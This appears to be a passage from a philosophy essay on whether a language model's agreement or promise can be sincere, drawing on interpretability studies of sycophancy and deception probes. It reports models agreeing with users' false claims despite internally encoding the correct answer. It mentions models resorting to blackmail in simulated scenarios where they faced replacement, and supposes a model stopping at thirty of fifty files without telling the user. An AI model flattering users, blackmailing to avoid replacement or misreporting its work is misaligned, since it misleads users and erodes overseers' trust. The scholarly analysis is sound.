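The same difference affects what people can do with someone else's belief. If Ana sees Ben take the long way round and infers that he thinks the bridge is closed, she has to judge for herself how reliable his opinion is. He may not know that she has noticed. If he tells her that it's closed, she can ask what he means and why he thinks so, and he has accepted responsibility for answering.

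Moran defines sincerity in terms of belief rather than taking responsibility, although his view looks like the beginning of a commitment account. Like D. H. Mellor, he says that a sincere speaker asserts what they take themselves to believe. He uses commitment to explain why sincerity matters. He argues that hearers couldn't value it just as a way to learn what speakers believe, because people are sometimes wrong about their own beliefs. Hearers value it because a sincere speaker is offering a claim that has survived some reflection and is prepared to explain and justify it.

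### Petra and the bear

In *The Importance of Sincerity*, Putriningrum tries to build a definition of sincerity from Moran's view. In its simplest form, the definition counts an assertion as sincere if the assertion lets the hearer know which claim the speaker is taking responsibility for. Putriningrum sees that this would count a deliberate lie as sincere, as long as the liar had answers ready. The definition therefore also requires that the speaker isn't consciously holding back what they really believe.

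Putriningrum then objects that a speaker can meet this further condition without taking any meaningful responsibility for her words. For example, Petra might be walking in a forest known for bears, panic at the possibility of one, and blurt out, "Look, there's a bear," without believing there is one. She isn't hiding anything or trying to deceive anyone, but she hasn't decided whether she is informing her companion or warning him, and she isn't prepared to justify what she said. Her companion would be wrong to infer from her lack of guile that she stands behind the claim. If sincerity is compatible with this much confusion, it doesn't reliably reveal a speaker's commitments, just as it doesn't reliably reveal their beliefs.

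Moran could reply that Petra is responsible for her words whether or not she has thought about it. Her companion is entitled to ask where she saw the bear, and to blame her for carelessness if she can't tell him. Putriningrum anticipates this reply and seems correct in answering that the companion's right to question Petra doesn't give him a reason to believe her.

The reply also brings back the liar problem. If anyone who says the words in the right setting becomes responsible for them, then honest and dishonest speakers are both responsible, and responsibility can't distinguish them. A commitment account of sincerity must therefore include the speaker's own attitude to that responsibility, and Petra has no such attitude.

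### Owens on meaning to be bound

Promises make this attitude easier to isolate, because a person who makes a promise usually intends to acquire an obligation. Ronquist reports in *Conventionalism and the wrong of promise breaking* that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined promising as communicating an intention to undertake an obligation by that very act of communication.

Intending to become obligated to do something isn't the same as intending to do it. In *A simple theory of promising* (2006), David Owens imagines telling someone who has hired a coach to take people to a demonstration that he has decided to come. He tells the organizer that it makes sense to plan on giving him a ride, but adds that he isn't promising. He intends to go but doesn't intend to owe it to anyone. In a case Owens takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes through a wedding ceremony with an old flame, thinking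 it is a rehearsal and that she is standing in for the woman he plans to marry the next day. Everything he does suggests that he intends to bind himself, but he has no such intention, and Owens thinks he is still free to marry the other woman.

In 2006, Owens still called a promise insincere if the speaker did not intend to keep it. In *Promising without intending* (2008), he argued that a promise need only communicate the intention to undertake an obligation, and that some people promise sincerely without intending to do what they promise. The change fits his view that promises exist to give people authority over one another's actions, not only information about them.

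Owens also compares promising with giving and commanding. To give someone a book sincerely, one must intend it to become theirs, whatever one expects them to do with it. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) describes commands as communicating an intention to bind someone else. An officer could intend an order to bind a soldier while privately hoping that the soldier disobeys. If the order is still sincere, perhaps a promise can be sincere when the speaker intends to bind himself but does not intend to keep it.

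Alexander Pruss (2020), in *Sincerity and promises*, describes someone who borrows a microscope and promises to return it on request. The borrower knows that a request will remind him of his promise and that he will then keep it, so he doesn't clutter his mind with an intention to return it. A reader, Martin Cooke, objected that the borrower must already have the intention, since nothing else explains his confidence. Pruss replied that expecting to do something isn't the same as intending to do it.

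Cooke's objection is hard to answer. The borrower is confident because he is someone who keeps his promises, and that sounds like a standing intention to keep them. Pruss (2010), in *Promises and intentions*, had himself suggested that an honest person may always have a background conditional intention to do whatever they succeed in promising. The microscope example therefore shows that a speaker needn't form a new intention for every promise, but not that a promise can be sincere without any intention to keep it.

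A promise can also be insincere even if the speaker knows they will do what they promised. Pruss imagines promising to have breakfast tomorrow while knowing that an alien is about to wipe the promise from his memory and that he'll have breakfast anyway. He thinks this promise would be insincere, because his breakfast would have nothing to do with having made it. In response to another reader, he allowed that the promise could bring about the action without his remembering it, for example through a signed note to himself.

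The case closest to Owens's view is that of a man who promises his accountability partner that he will stop drinking. He has broken this promise so often that neither expects him to keep it. Pruss thinks that someone who promises normally takes on an obligation and testifies that they will do as they say. Here the man's record cancels the testimony, but he still takes on the obligation, because owing it to his partner makes him a little more likely to stay sober.

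If sincerity concerned only the testimony, this promise would have no sincerity condition. Pruss rejects that conclusion because the drinker would still seem insincere if he didn't even *intend* to stop. His partner no longer expects him to succeed but may reasonably assume that he means to try. Pruss makes an exception for a case in which a neuroscientist will erase the promise from the man's memory if she detects an intention to keep it. The man is then more likely to stay sober if he doesn't intend to, but he ought to tell his partner that he lacks the intention. A missing intention may be harmless when the other person knows about it, which is a more modest conclusion than Owens's.

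Tom promised to meet Priya for lunch with no intention of going, and she doesn't know this. He does mean to become obligated, so if sincerity required only that, his promise would be sincere. But Marsili counts it as insincere, and nearly everyone in Marsili's earlier experiments called such a promise a lie. Owens himself explained in 2006 that insincere promisers deceive people by taking on an obligation they don't intend to meet.

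A defender of Owens could say that Tom promised sincerely but deceived Priya about what he would do. The distinction is useful, and participants who called the promise a lie may have been reacting to the deception. But it gives "sincere" an odd meaning. When Priya asks whether Tom was sincere, she wants to know whether he meant to come to lunch, because she already knows that he meant her to hold him to it.

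Owens's view also has trouble accounting for insincere promises. In 2006 he held that only people who intend to take on a promissory obligation acquire one. If sincerity consists in that same intention, anyone who lacks it hasn't promised, and every insincere promise is a misfire rather than an abuse. His 2016 wording suggests a way round this. He wrote that people create the obligation by *communicating* the intention, and they can communicate intentions they don't have. Someone who promises with their fingers crossed could then be both bound by the promise and insincere in making it.

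### Habermas and the test of later conduct

Tom can't settle Priya's question by answering it, because he would say he meant it whether or not he did. In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a speaker raises several claims at once: that what they say is true, that they are right to say it given the norms that apply, and that they mean it. A hearer can contest any of these. Habermas considers sincerity distinctive because a speaker can support the claims to truth and rightness with arguments, but can support the claim to sincerity only by behaving consistently with what they said.

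On this view, a speaker has to answer for their sincerity. Ana can ask Ben to defend what he said about the bridge, and she can also expect him to act as though he believes it. If he agrees that it's closed and then sets off towards it, he owes her an explanation.

This doesn't solve the liar problem, because liars raise the claim to sincerity too. For Habermas, a sincere speaker is still one who voices the thoughts or intentions they really have. Later conduct is only evidence of sincerity, since people can break a promise they meant to keep, or keep one they had not meant to keep. Priya would learn more from a dozen lunches than from one, and still more from how he behaves after missing one.

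### Two versions of the commitment account

The commitment itself can't distinguish sincere speakers from liars, so an account of sincerity has to add an attitude towards it. One version generalises Owens's condition on promises:

*A speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker means to be bound by the commitment that acts of that kind create.*

This version excludes people who never meant their words to count, such as the promiser with crossed fingers. It also explains what is missing when Petra cries out about the bear. But it counts most liars as sincere. When Ben lies to Ana about the bridge, he wants her to treat his claim as one he will answer for, because otherwise she might ignore it. Anyone who adopts this version has to say that Ben sincerely takes responsibility for his claim and that his lie is wrong for some other reason.

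The other version asks more of the speaker, and stays closer to Moran's explanation of why sincerity matters:

*A speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker is ready, at the time of speaking, to answer for what they said.*

Answering for a promise has to include doing what one promised. Otherwise Tom would count as sincere if he planned to skip lunch and apologise nicely. With this requirement, that plan would make him insincere, while the man who borrowed the microscope still counts as sincere even if he has not formed an intention to return it.

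Answering for an assertion means defending or withdrawing it, and accepting criticism if it is false. A careful liar may seem ready to do all of this. Ben, for example, could have a story prepared about a barrier and a policeman. To exclude him, the account must require speakers to be ready to give their actual reasons, and to withdraw the claim if those reasons don't support it. Ben isn't ready to do that, because his honest answer to "How do you know?" would reveal his lie.

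This brings the readiness version close to the expressive account, since a speaker's actual reasons are things they believe. Unlike Michael Ridge's version of the expressive account, though, it doesn't require speakers to have any view about their own beliefs. A small child who says the dog is hungry can be ready to explain that its bowl is empty. Readiness is also easier to check than belief, because a hearer can ask the question and see how the speaker responds.

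The two versions set different conditions for a model's "I agree" to be sincere. In the subtraction exchange, the first requires the model to intend to be answerable for the claim that 18 minus 12 is 5. Under the second, sincerity depends on what the model was ready to do if the user asked for the working, including whether it was ready to take the answer back. In the fifty-files exchange, being ready to answer for its words includes being ready to open every file and to tell the user if it stops at thirty.

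## Whether a model has the state its "I agree" expresses

Under the expressive account, a model's "Yes, I agree" in the subtraction exchange is sincere only if the model has the belief it expresses, and its "Agreed" in the fifty-files exchange is sincere only if it has the intention it expresses. Researchers can record every number a language model computes while producing an answer, and several teams have searched those numbers for signs of what happens when a model agrees.

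For "I agree" to be sincere on the expressive account, the model would need the belief or intention that the words express, and the words would have to come from that state. The state would also have to belong to whoever is speaking, and it is unclear whether it does if the model is playing a character.

### Agreeing with 5 and agreeing with 6

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points from one kind of reply lie mostly to one side of the points from other replies, researchers can draw an arrow from the middle of one group to the middle of the other and use it to sort new replies.

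Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method to find out whether models treat agreement with a true claim differently from agreement with a false one. The subtraction exchange adapts one of their examples. They sorted replies by whether the model agreed with the user and whether its answer was correct:

| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
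|---|---|---|
| **Model agrees** | Genuine agreement (user claims 6, model answers 6) | Sycophantic agreement (user claims 5, model answers 5) |
| **Model disagrees** | Correct disagreement (user claims 5, model answers 6) | Incorrect disagreement (user claims 6, model answers 5) |

To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when nobody had offered an opinion. The model had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most probable answer, and give the right answer in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies. The questions covered simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements, such as which country a city is in.

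For each behaviour, they computed a direction *w* by subtracting one average from another:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{j \in D^-} h_j$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the end of a reply, *D*⁺ is the set of replies that show the behaviour, and *D*⁻ is the set that don't. A new reply's score is the product *h · w*, which is higher the further the reply lies along the arrow. The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the scores sorted replies. For sycophantic agreement, AUROC is the chance that a random sycophantic reply scores higher than a random reply of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

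In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the scores for the two kinds of agreement reached only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 but passed 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, showed the same pattern. In its early layers, 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements were misclassified as genuine, compared with 749 in its late layers. The early layers seem to represent only that a reply agrees with the user, while later layers also represent something about what it agrees with.

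A direction can distinguish between kinds of replies without helping to produce them. To test for a causal role, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it answers (*h* + *αw*). In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, while the largest side effect on another behaviour averaged 1.0. Steering against the genuine direction changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points, with side effects of 0.4. Two smaller models gave similar results. Praise for the user ("You are brilliant") had its own direction, and the researchers could increase or decrease praise without much effect on either kind of agreement.

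The effects were much weaker on questions that people often get wrong, such as what lies underneath Denver Airport. Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering, and between 45.3% and 52.7% of the time with strong steering.

### "Genuine" does not mean sincere

Vennemeyer and colleagues call an agreement genuine if the user's claim was true and the model could have given the answer unprompted. Under the expressive account, sincerity depends instead on whether the speaker believes the claim when agreeing.

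Suppose a user says the answer is 6 and the model agrees, but it would have agreed just as readily with 5. This counts as genuine agreement. If the model believes the answer is 6, the simplest version of the expressive account also counts the agreement as sincere, even though the belief had nothing to do with the reply. The model is then like Sara, who told the factory guards that she loved vanilla ice cream, which happened to be true.

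Suppose the user claims 5 and the model then comes to treat 5 as the answer. Its agreement counts as sycophantic, but the model is sincere and wrong, like Catriona with her fake snow. The test of the model's knowledge can't rule this out, because it only shows what the model answers in a neutral conversation, not what it holds after hearing from the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the test as a practical filter, not a definition of knowledge.

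The researchers also wrote the replies from which they computed the main directions. When Qwen3-30B wrote its own replies, it hardly ever agreed with the false claims in these datasets. The separation in its middle layers may therefore come from recognising that a sentence is false, which it could do whoever wrote the sentence. Steering tests the model's own behaviour more directly because it changes what the model outputs, but a direction that can induce sycophancy may not be what normally produces it.

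Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused these data to train probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Their best sycophancy probe scored 0.88 on arithmetic after training on other topics. They acknowledge that part of this score could come from detecting replies that echo the user, because they didn't separately check whether the probes could tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

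### Insincere or merely credulous?

Suppose a model answers 6 when asked neutrally but 5 after a user claims the answer is 5. The model may still treat 5 as wrong, in which case its agreement is insincere. Or the user's claim may have changed which answer it treats as correct, in which case the model is gullible rather than insincere.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect a user's error even when they agree with it. Pandey examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in twelve open models. The heads that responded most to whether a user's opinion was right or wrong were largely the same ones that responded most to whether a statement was true or false when no user was involved, with a median overlap of 67%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its sycophancy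 from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed.

This is good evidence that the heads help a model resist false opinions, but weaker evidence that their signal is still there when the model gives in. The main comparison is between prompts with wrong opinions and prompts with right ones, regardless of how the model answered, and Gemma-2-2B resisted most of the wrong opinions. A signal that something is false is also less than a belief that it is false. Pandey uses "lying" only for a pattern of activations and doesn't claim that the model intends to deceive anyone.

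In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tracked how three small models formed answers, using multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until a user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the activations behind the answer at around layer 12 and had biased the model's retrieval of an answer by the time it occurred at layer 17. Before layer 17, the right answer was no more probable than the others, so the model didn't visibly settle on the right answer and then override it. Disabling a few of the early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy nearly intact.

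When the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and named no alternative, a largely different set of heads was involved. Several of them strongly encoded the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. That looks more like insincerity, since the model still encodes the correct answer when it gives it up. When the user states an opinion, the model looks more like someone who simply believed what they heard.

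Larger models also show signs of credulity. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took questions that the models could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but followed an apparent expert far more often than either. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's answer, whereas a model that was flattering the user would presumably have switched to the user's.

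Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. People who agree only to please someone tend to stop when that person can't hear them, so this is evidence against flattery as the explanation. It isn't decisive, because the researchers also told the models in both cases that only correctness would count, which may have reduced any pressure to please. Training could also leave a model with a habit of deferring that no longer depends on who will see the answer.

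A model that resists users' suggestions isn't necessarily honest, either. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted the same suggestion from a credible source much less often (27% compared with 98%), even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, those models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

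Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis. It therefore measures deference with questions on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and excludes prompts that contain new evidence. Any remaining shift towards the user's view is unwarranted, but it could still be sincere, because gullible people sincerely change their minds without evidence.

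Both diagnoses assume that the model had a fairly stable belief to abandon or conceal. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a sycophantic agreement rate of 93% for prompts with a casual framing, 5% for a neutral framing and 2% for an expert framing. People don't usually stop believing something because a question sounds casual. When a model's answer depends so heavily on framing, it is hard to say which answer expresses its real belief, and there is no obvious reason to choose the neutral one.

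Agreement on matters of opinion makes this harder, because there is no correct answer to check the model against. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared models giving in on facts with models dropping a neutral stance to endorse a user's opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on facts detected capitulation on opinions almost as well as one trained on opinions (0.91 against 0.93). In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on facts scored 0.61, against 0.92 for the one trained on opinions. The same "I agree" may therefore have different causes in different models, and findings about subtraction may not extend to political opinions.

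### Moore's paradox as a test for models

A competent speaker should notice something wrong with "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on such sentences. They asked whether what a speaker named Robin says makes sense when she says, for instance, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

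Rewording the sentence made little difference to the models' answers, but changing the speech act made a large one, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. In one version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. This is sensible, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't express a belief in it. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't, while acceptance of an ordinary coherent sentence rose by 6 and 15 points, respectively.

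Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these verdicts by considering what Robin was in a position to say. They relied on a theory in which a listener interprets an utterance *u* by working out which situations *s* would lead a speaker to produce it:

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S(u \mid s)$$

*S* is how likely the speaker is to say *u* in a given situation, *P* is how likely that situation was to begin with, and *L* is the listener's conclusion. A listener who hears a sentence from Robin should rule out any situation in which Robin would never say it.

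The researchers asked each model separately to predict what Robin would say in a given situation and to infer her situation from what she said. They used twelve situations that varied the facts, Robin's evidence and her beliefs. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, in line with the rule that one should assert only what one believes. They did not predict that she would say "It's safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence and asked to infer her situation, many of the same models treated this situation as a likely source. Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned before answering.

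The models' written reasoning suggests how they reached their verdicts. When the sentence appeared without context, about 70% of the reasoning chains rejected it by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. None of the chains worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer, but here it fits the mismatch between the two sets of ratings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers.

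Knowing the belief rule is different from following it, since most people follow it without being able to state it, and a liar may be able to state it well. The models in this experiment judged Robin's words, not their own, so a model could fail the test and still assert only what it believes, or pass it and still tell users what they want to hear. For example, a model might agree in one conversation that 18 minus 12 is 5 and answer 6 in the next. If it believed 6 throughout, it has split a Moorean sentence across two conversations, and neither user can notice the conflict because each sees only one of the answers.

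### Looking for an intention before the action

In the fifty-files exchange, the model would need a state that is present when it replies "Agreed" and then guides what it does. Models seem to plan ahead over short stretches of text. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picked a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. When they suppressed that word in the activations, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

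Bajwa and Poesio came closer to detecting an intention. They cut the last five words from each of 306 true statements and put the remaining words after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Those words were the same under both instructions and could still lead to a true or a false ending. Their best probes identified the instruction with perfect accuracy from the model's activations on those words alone.

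However, the probes may have detected only a trace of the instruction. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the model along these directions in new scenarios, an AI judge's ratings of how deceptively the model behaved changed by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. An intention to deceive should affect what someone says more than that.

Neither experiment involves agreeing to a task that takes fifty steps. To find an intention behind "Agreed", researchers would need to find a pattern that is present when the model says it and that predicts whether the model will open all the files. They would then need to alter the pattern and see whether the model's behavior changed. Counting how often models do what they agreed to do wouldn't be enough, since failing to do it doesn't mean the agreement was insincere.

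A model's words can also guide it without any prior intention. "Agreed, I'll open each one in turn" stays in the conversation, and the model takes it into account at each later step. The sentence works a little like the signed note that Pruss's forgetful promiser leaves for himself. It might keep the model opening files up to the fiftieth, even if the model had no intention of doing so when it produced the sentence. That would serve the user well, but the expressive account requires the speaker to have the intention when they give their word.

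### Asking the model whether it meant it

Ridge's version of the account makes sincerity depend on what the model believes about its own state. A model that has just deferred to the user about subtraction will probably also say, if asked, that it meant what it said. Researchers therefore need a way to compare that answer with the model's internal state when it agreed.

In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept behind the word in the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text, as a belief about one's own intention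 should. In a related experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in models and asked them whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept only about a fifth of the time.

What a model reports can also differ from what it does. Bajwa and Poesio measured the effects of steering in two ways. They asked the model whether the assistant in a transcript was behaving sycophantically, and had an AI judge score the model's own replies for sycophancy. Steering along one direction raised the judge's score from about 1 to 9.7 out of 10, but made the model *less* inclined to find sycophancy in the transcript. This is an extreme case, since the steered replies were barely coherent, but it is a reason not to rely on a model's judgment of whether it is being sycophantic.

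Current models may have beliefs about some of their states but not others. On Ridge's version, a model with no view about whether it believes that 18 minus 12 is 5 would be neither sincere nor insincere when it agrees that it is, like the small child who says that the dog is hungry.

Developers also shape what a model says about its own attitudes. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants them to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

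Anthropic's caution is about what Claude's endorsement shows about the constitution, not about whether Claude is sincere. People raised in a religion may believe its creed, but their saying so is weak evidence that the creed is true. Claude's endorsement could likewise express a state it has, even if training put the state there. But training might also produce the words without the state, so the endorsement is weak evidence of Claude's sincerity too.

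### The actor and the character

An actor who says "I promise" on stage hasn't promised anything. Austin called such utterances "in a peculiar way hollow or void" and set them aside as parasitic on the ordinary use of language. The actor isn't being insincere either, because the audience doesn't take the words to express the actor's own intention.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that chat models are best understood as playing characters. On this view, the model produces what a helpful assistant would say, and its "I agree" would belong to that character roughly as Hamlet's lines belong to Hamlet. Zheng and colleagues similarly compare acting a part with reading aloud, which a speaker can do whatever they believe.

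How readily a model agrees depends on the character it plays. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave thirteen small open models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character responded to 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But in most of the models, giving the model a character made it agree less, so if the default assistant is also a character, it is an unusually agreeable one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 0.05 in character and 0.36 with no character assigned, on a scale where 1 means agreeing every time.

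The comparison with the stage has limits. Theatre audiences know not to rely on an actor's promises, but someone who asks a model to check a sum may well rely on the answer. Actors also have their own beliefs and plans offstage, which is why we can say they don't mean their lines. It isn't clear that a model has any beliefs apart from those of the characters it plays.

Could the character's beliefs be enough? Hamlet's can't make anyone sincere, because they exist only in the play. But the assistant isn't fictional in quite the same way, since it can do subtraction and open real files. Suppose that a system playing the assistant reliably answers 6, corrects people who say 5, and uses 6 in further calculations. These dispositions are real, and on some views of belief they are most of what it takes to believe that the answer is 6. If the speaker is the assistant, as the running system brings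 it about, then its "I agree" could express a belief of its own. (Whether the words could also count as the deployer's is a question about proxy speech.)

This requires the dispositions to be reasonably stable while the system plays the part. A character that agrees with a false claim in casual conversation but rejects it when asked neutrally doesn't have a settled belief to express. The figures in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* suggest that this can happen even when nobody has asked the model to change character.

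### Tiehen's argument that models can't perform speech acts

A model's "I agree" can be sincere or insincere only if it is a speech act. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that it isn't. Tiehen starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was more likely if people had recently prayed for it. Prayer might bring rain, or people might pray during droughts, which tend to end in rain anyway. The correlation fits both explanations, so a system needs some causal assumptions to start with, and on Pearl's view standard language models have none.

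Tiehen then argues that understanding minds requires a causal theory, which includes principles such as "beliefs and desires combine to cause actions". If models can't grasp causes, they can't have such a theory, and so they have no concept of belief. Tiehen also adapts an analysis from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, on which a speaker who asserts something must intend to give the hearer a belief by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. A speaker with no concept of belief can't intend this. Tiehen takes no position on whether models have other intentions, and thinks the argument extends to every kind of speech act. If the argument succeeds, a model's "I agree" always misfires.

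The premise about causes is open to doubt. Pearl's point applies to systems that only observe, but developers now also train models by having them act. For example, a model may change a line of code and run the program to see whether the bug is gone, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl about causal reasoning in language models.

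Tiehen also says that regular lying or blackmail by models would be much stronger evidence against the argument than their high scores on tests of reasoning about other minds. Models might do well on those tests by learning how words like "think" and "want" occur in text. If they really understood people, Tiehen would expect them to use that understanding to get what they want. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers resorted to blackmail in simulated companies that planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenarios to make blackmail tempting, so this isn't the regular conduct that Tiehen has in mind. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Tiehen's picture of a model that produces text without any idea of an audience.

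The best reply is to reject the analysis of assertion. Tiehen concedes that the argument may fail if asserting something means expressing a belief and a speaker can do that without the concept of belief. Small children seem to do so when they say that the dog is hungry. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that artificial speakers can perform speech acts under certain conditions. Tiehen explains that they would require a speaker to have an objective instead of an intention, because it is less controversial that machines have objectives. That change alone wouldn't answer Tiehen, who thinks that models can't have objectives about other people's beliefs either.

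The strength of the reply depends on what it takes to express a belief. McKenna's condition requires the kind of intention that Tiehen thinks models can't form. On Davis's account, the speaker must be trying to indicate a belief, which also seems to require some idea of what a belief is. Eriksson's suggestion that convention can largely replace such intentions is the most favourable to models, because their "I agree" could then express a belief through the way English speakers use the phrase. The model would still need to have the belief for its agreement to be sincere.

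## Whether a model can take on a commitment

If "Agreed, I'll open each one in turn" is a commitment, the user has a claim against someone. They can expect all fifty files to be opened, and can ask for an explanation if the log lists only thirty. Both versions of the commitment account tie sincerity to the speaker's attitude towards this kind of responsibility. Before applying either version to a model, we need to know what something must be like to have such a responsibility.

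### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists who build systems out of several interacting programs need a precise way to record who has undertaken what. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a format that goes back to around 2000 and has six slots:

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

The debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the action *α* once the trigger *φ* has occurred, within the time window *δ*, unless the release *ρ* ends the commitment. The fifty-files exchange fills the slots like this:

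| Slot | In the fifty-files exchange | Doubts when a model is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| **Debtor** | Whoever or whatever said "Agreed" | Could be the trained model, this one conversation, the assistant character or the deployer, and perhaps none of them owes anything |
| **Creditor** | The user | None |
| **Trigger** | The user gives access to the folder | None |
| **Action** | Opening all fifty files, one by one | None, provided the model has a tool for opening files |
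| **Release** | The user says the model can stop | The model may lose track of the release, or take someone else's word for it |
| **Window** | Before the model reports on the folder, though nobody said so | The debtor may be gone by the time the user checks |

Most parts of a commitment are no harder to identify for a model than for a person. A model that promises something it has no means of doing raises a separate problem. The serious doubts are about the debtor (the party that is committed) and whether it lasts.

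A record like this doesn't require much of a debtor. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) have language models use similar records to hand work to one another. When one model asks another to do a task, the record is marked "requested", and the second model has no duty yet. If it accepts, the record changes to "agreed", and rules then limit what each model may do. The first model stays responsible for checking on the task. If the second model fails, the record changes to "violated", and the first model closes it and may give the task to another.

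This is good engineering, and it raised the teams' task scores by up to 18.7 points over other methods. The researchers also gave the teams a responsibility score, which averaged how often they reported failures, how often they changed course afterwards, how often they worked around the failures, and how much of the task they completed. But when a record is marked "violated", nobody in the system has a grievance, and the model that failed is no worse off. A person who breaks a promise is answerable for it, and it isn't obvious what a model would need to be answerable in the same way.

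### What a model has to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose that a speaker can make assertions only if it is open to sanctions and its outputs have the function of describing things. The outputs of a model that has only learned to continue text don't have this function. Further training for accuracy may supply it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that people still can't sanction the resulting model. If they are right, the model's "Yes, I agree" in the subtraction exchange doesn't assert anything.

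Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that under the sanctions requirement, people must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and that some chatbots are sensitive to it in a way, since human ratings shape them during training. But they don't think losing credibility can be bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

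One argument that interests matter uses an imagined thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and its readings still aren't assertions.

The example is persuasive about thermometers, but how far it extends to models depends on what an interest is, which Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. Unlike a thermometer, the models that resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement in the 2025 experiments acted as though replacement was bad for them, though this is only weak evidence that they cared.

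One might also object that a speaker can be accountable without having anything to lose. Marsili counts an anonymous poster as accountable for a false claim even if nobody will ever find out who wrote it. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, because they require only that people *could* sanction the speaker, and readers could sanction the poster if they learned the name. But even if readers knew which model had made a claim, they would have no way to sanction it.

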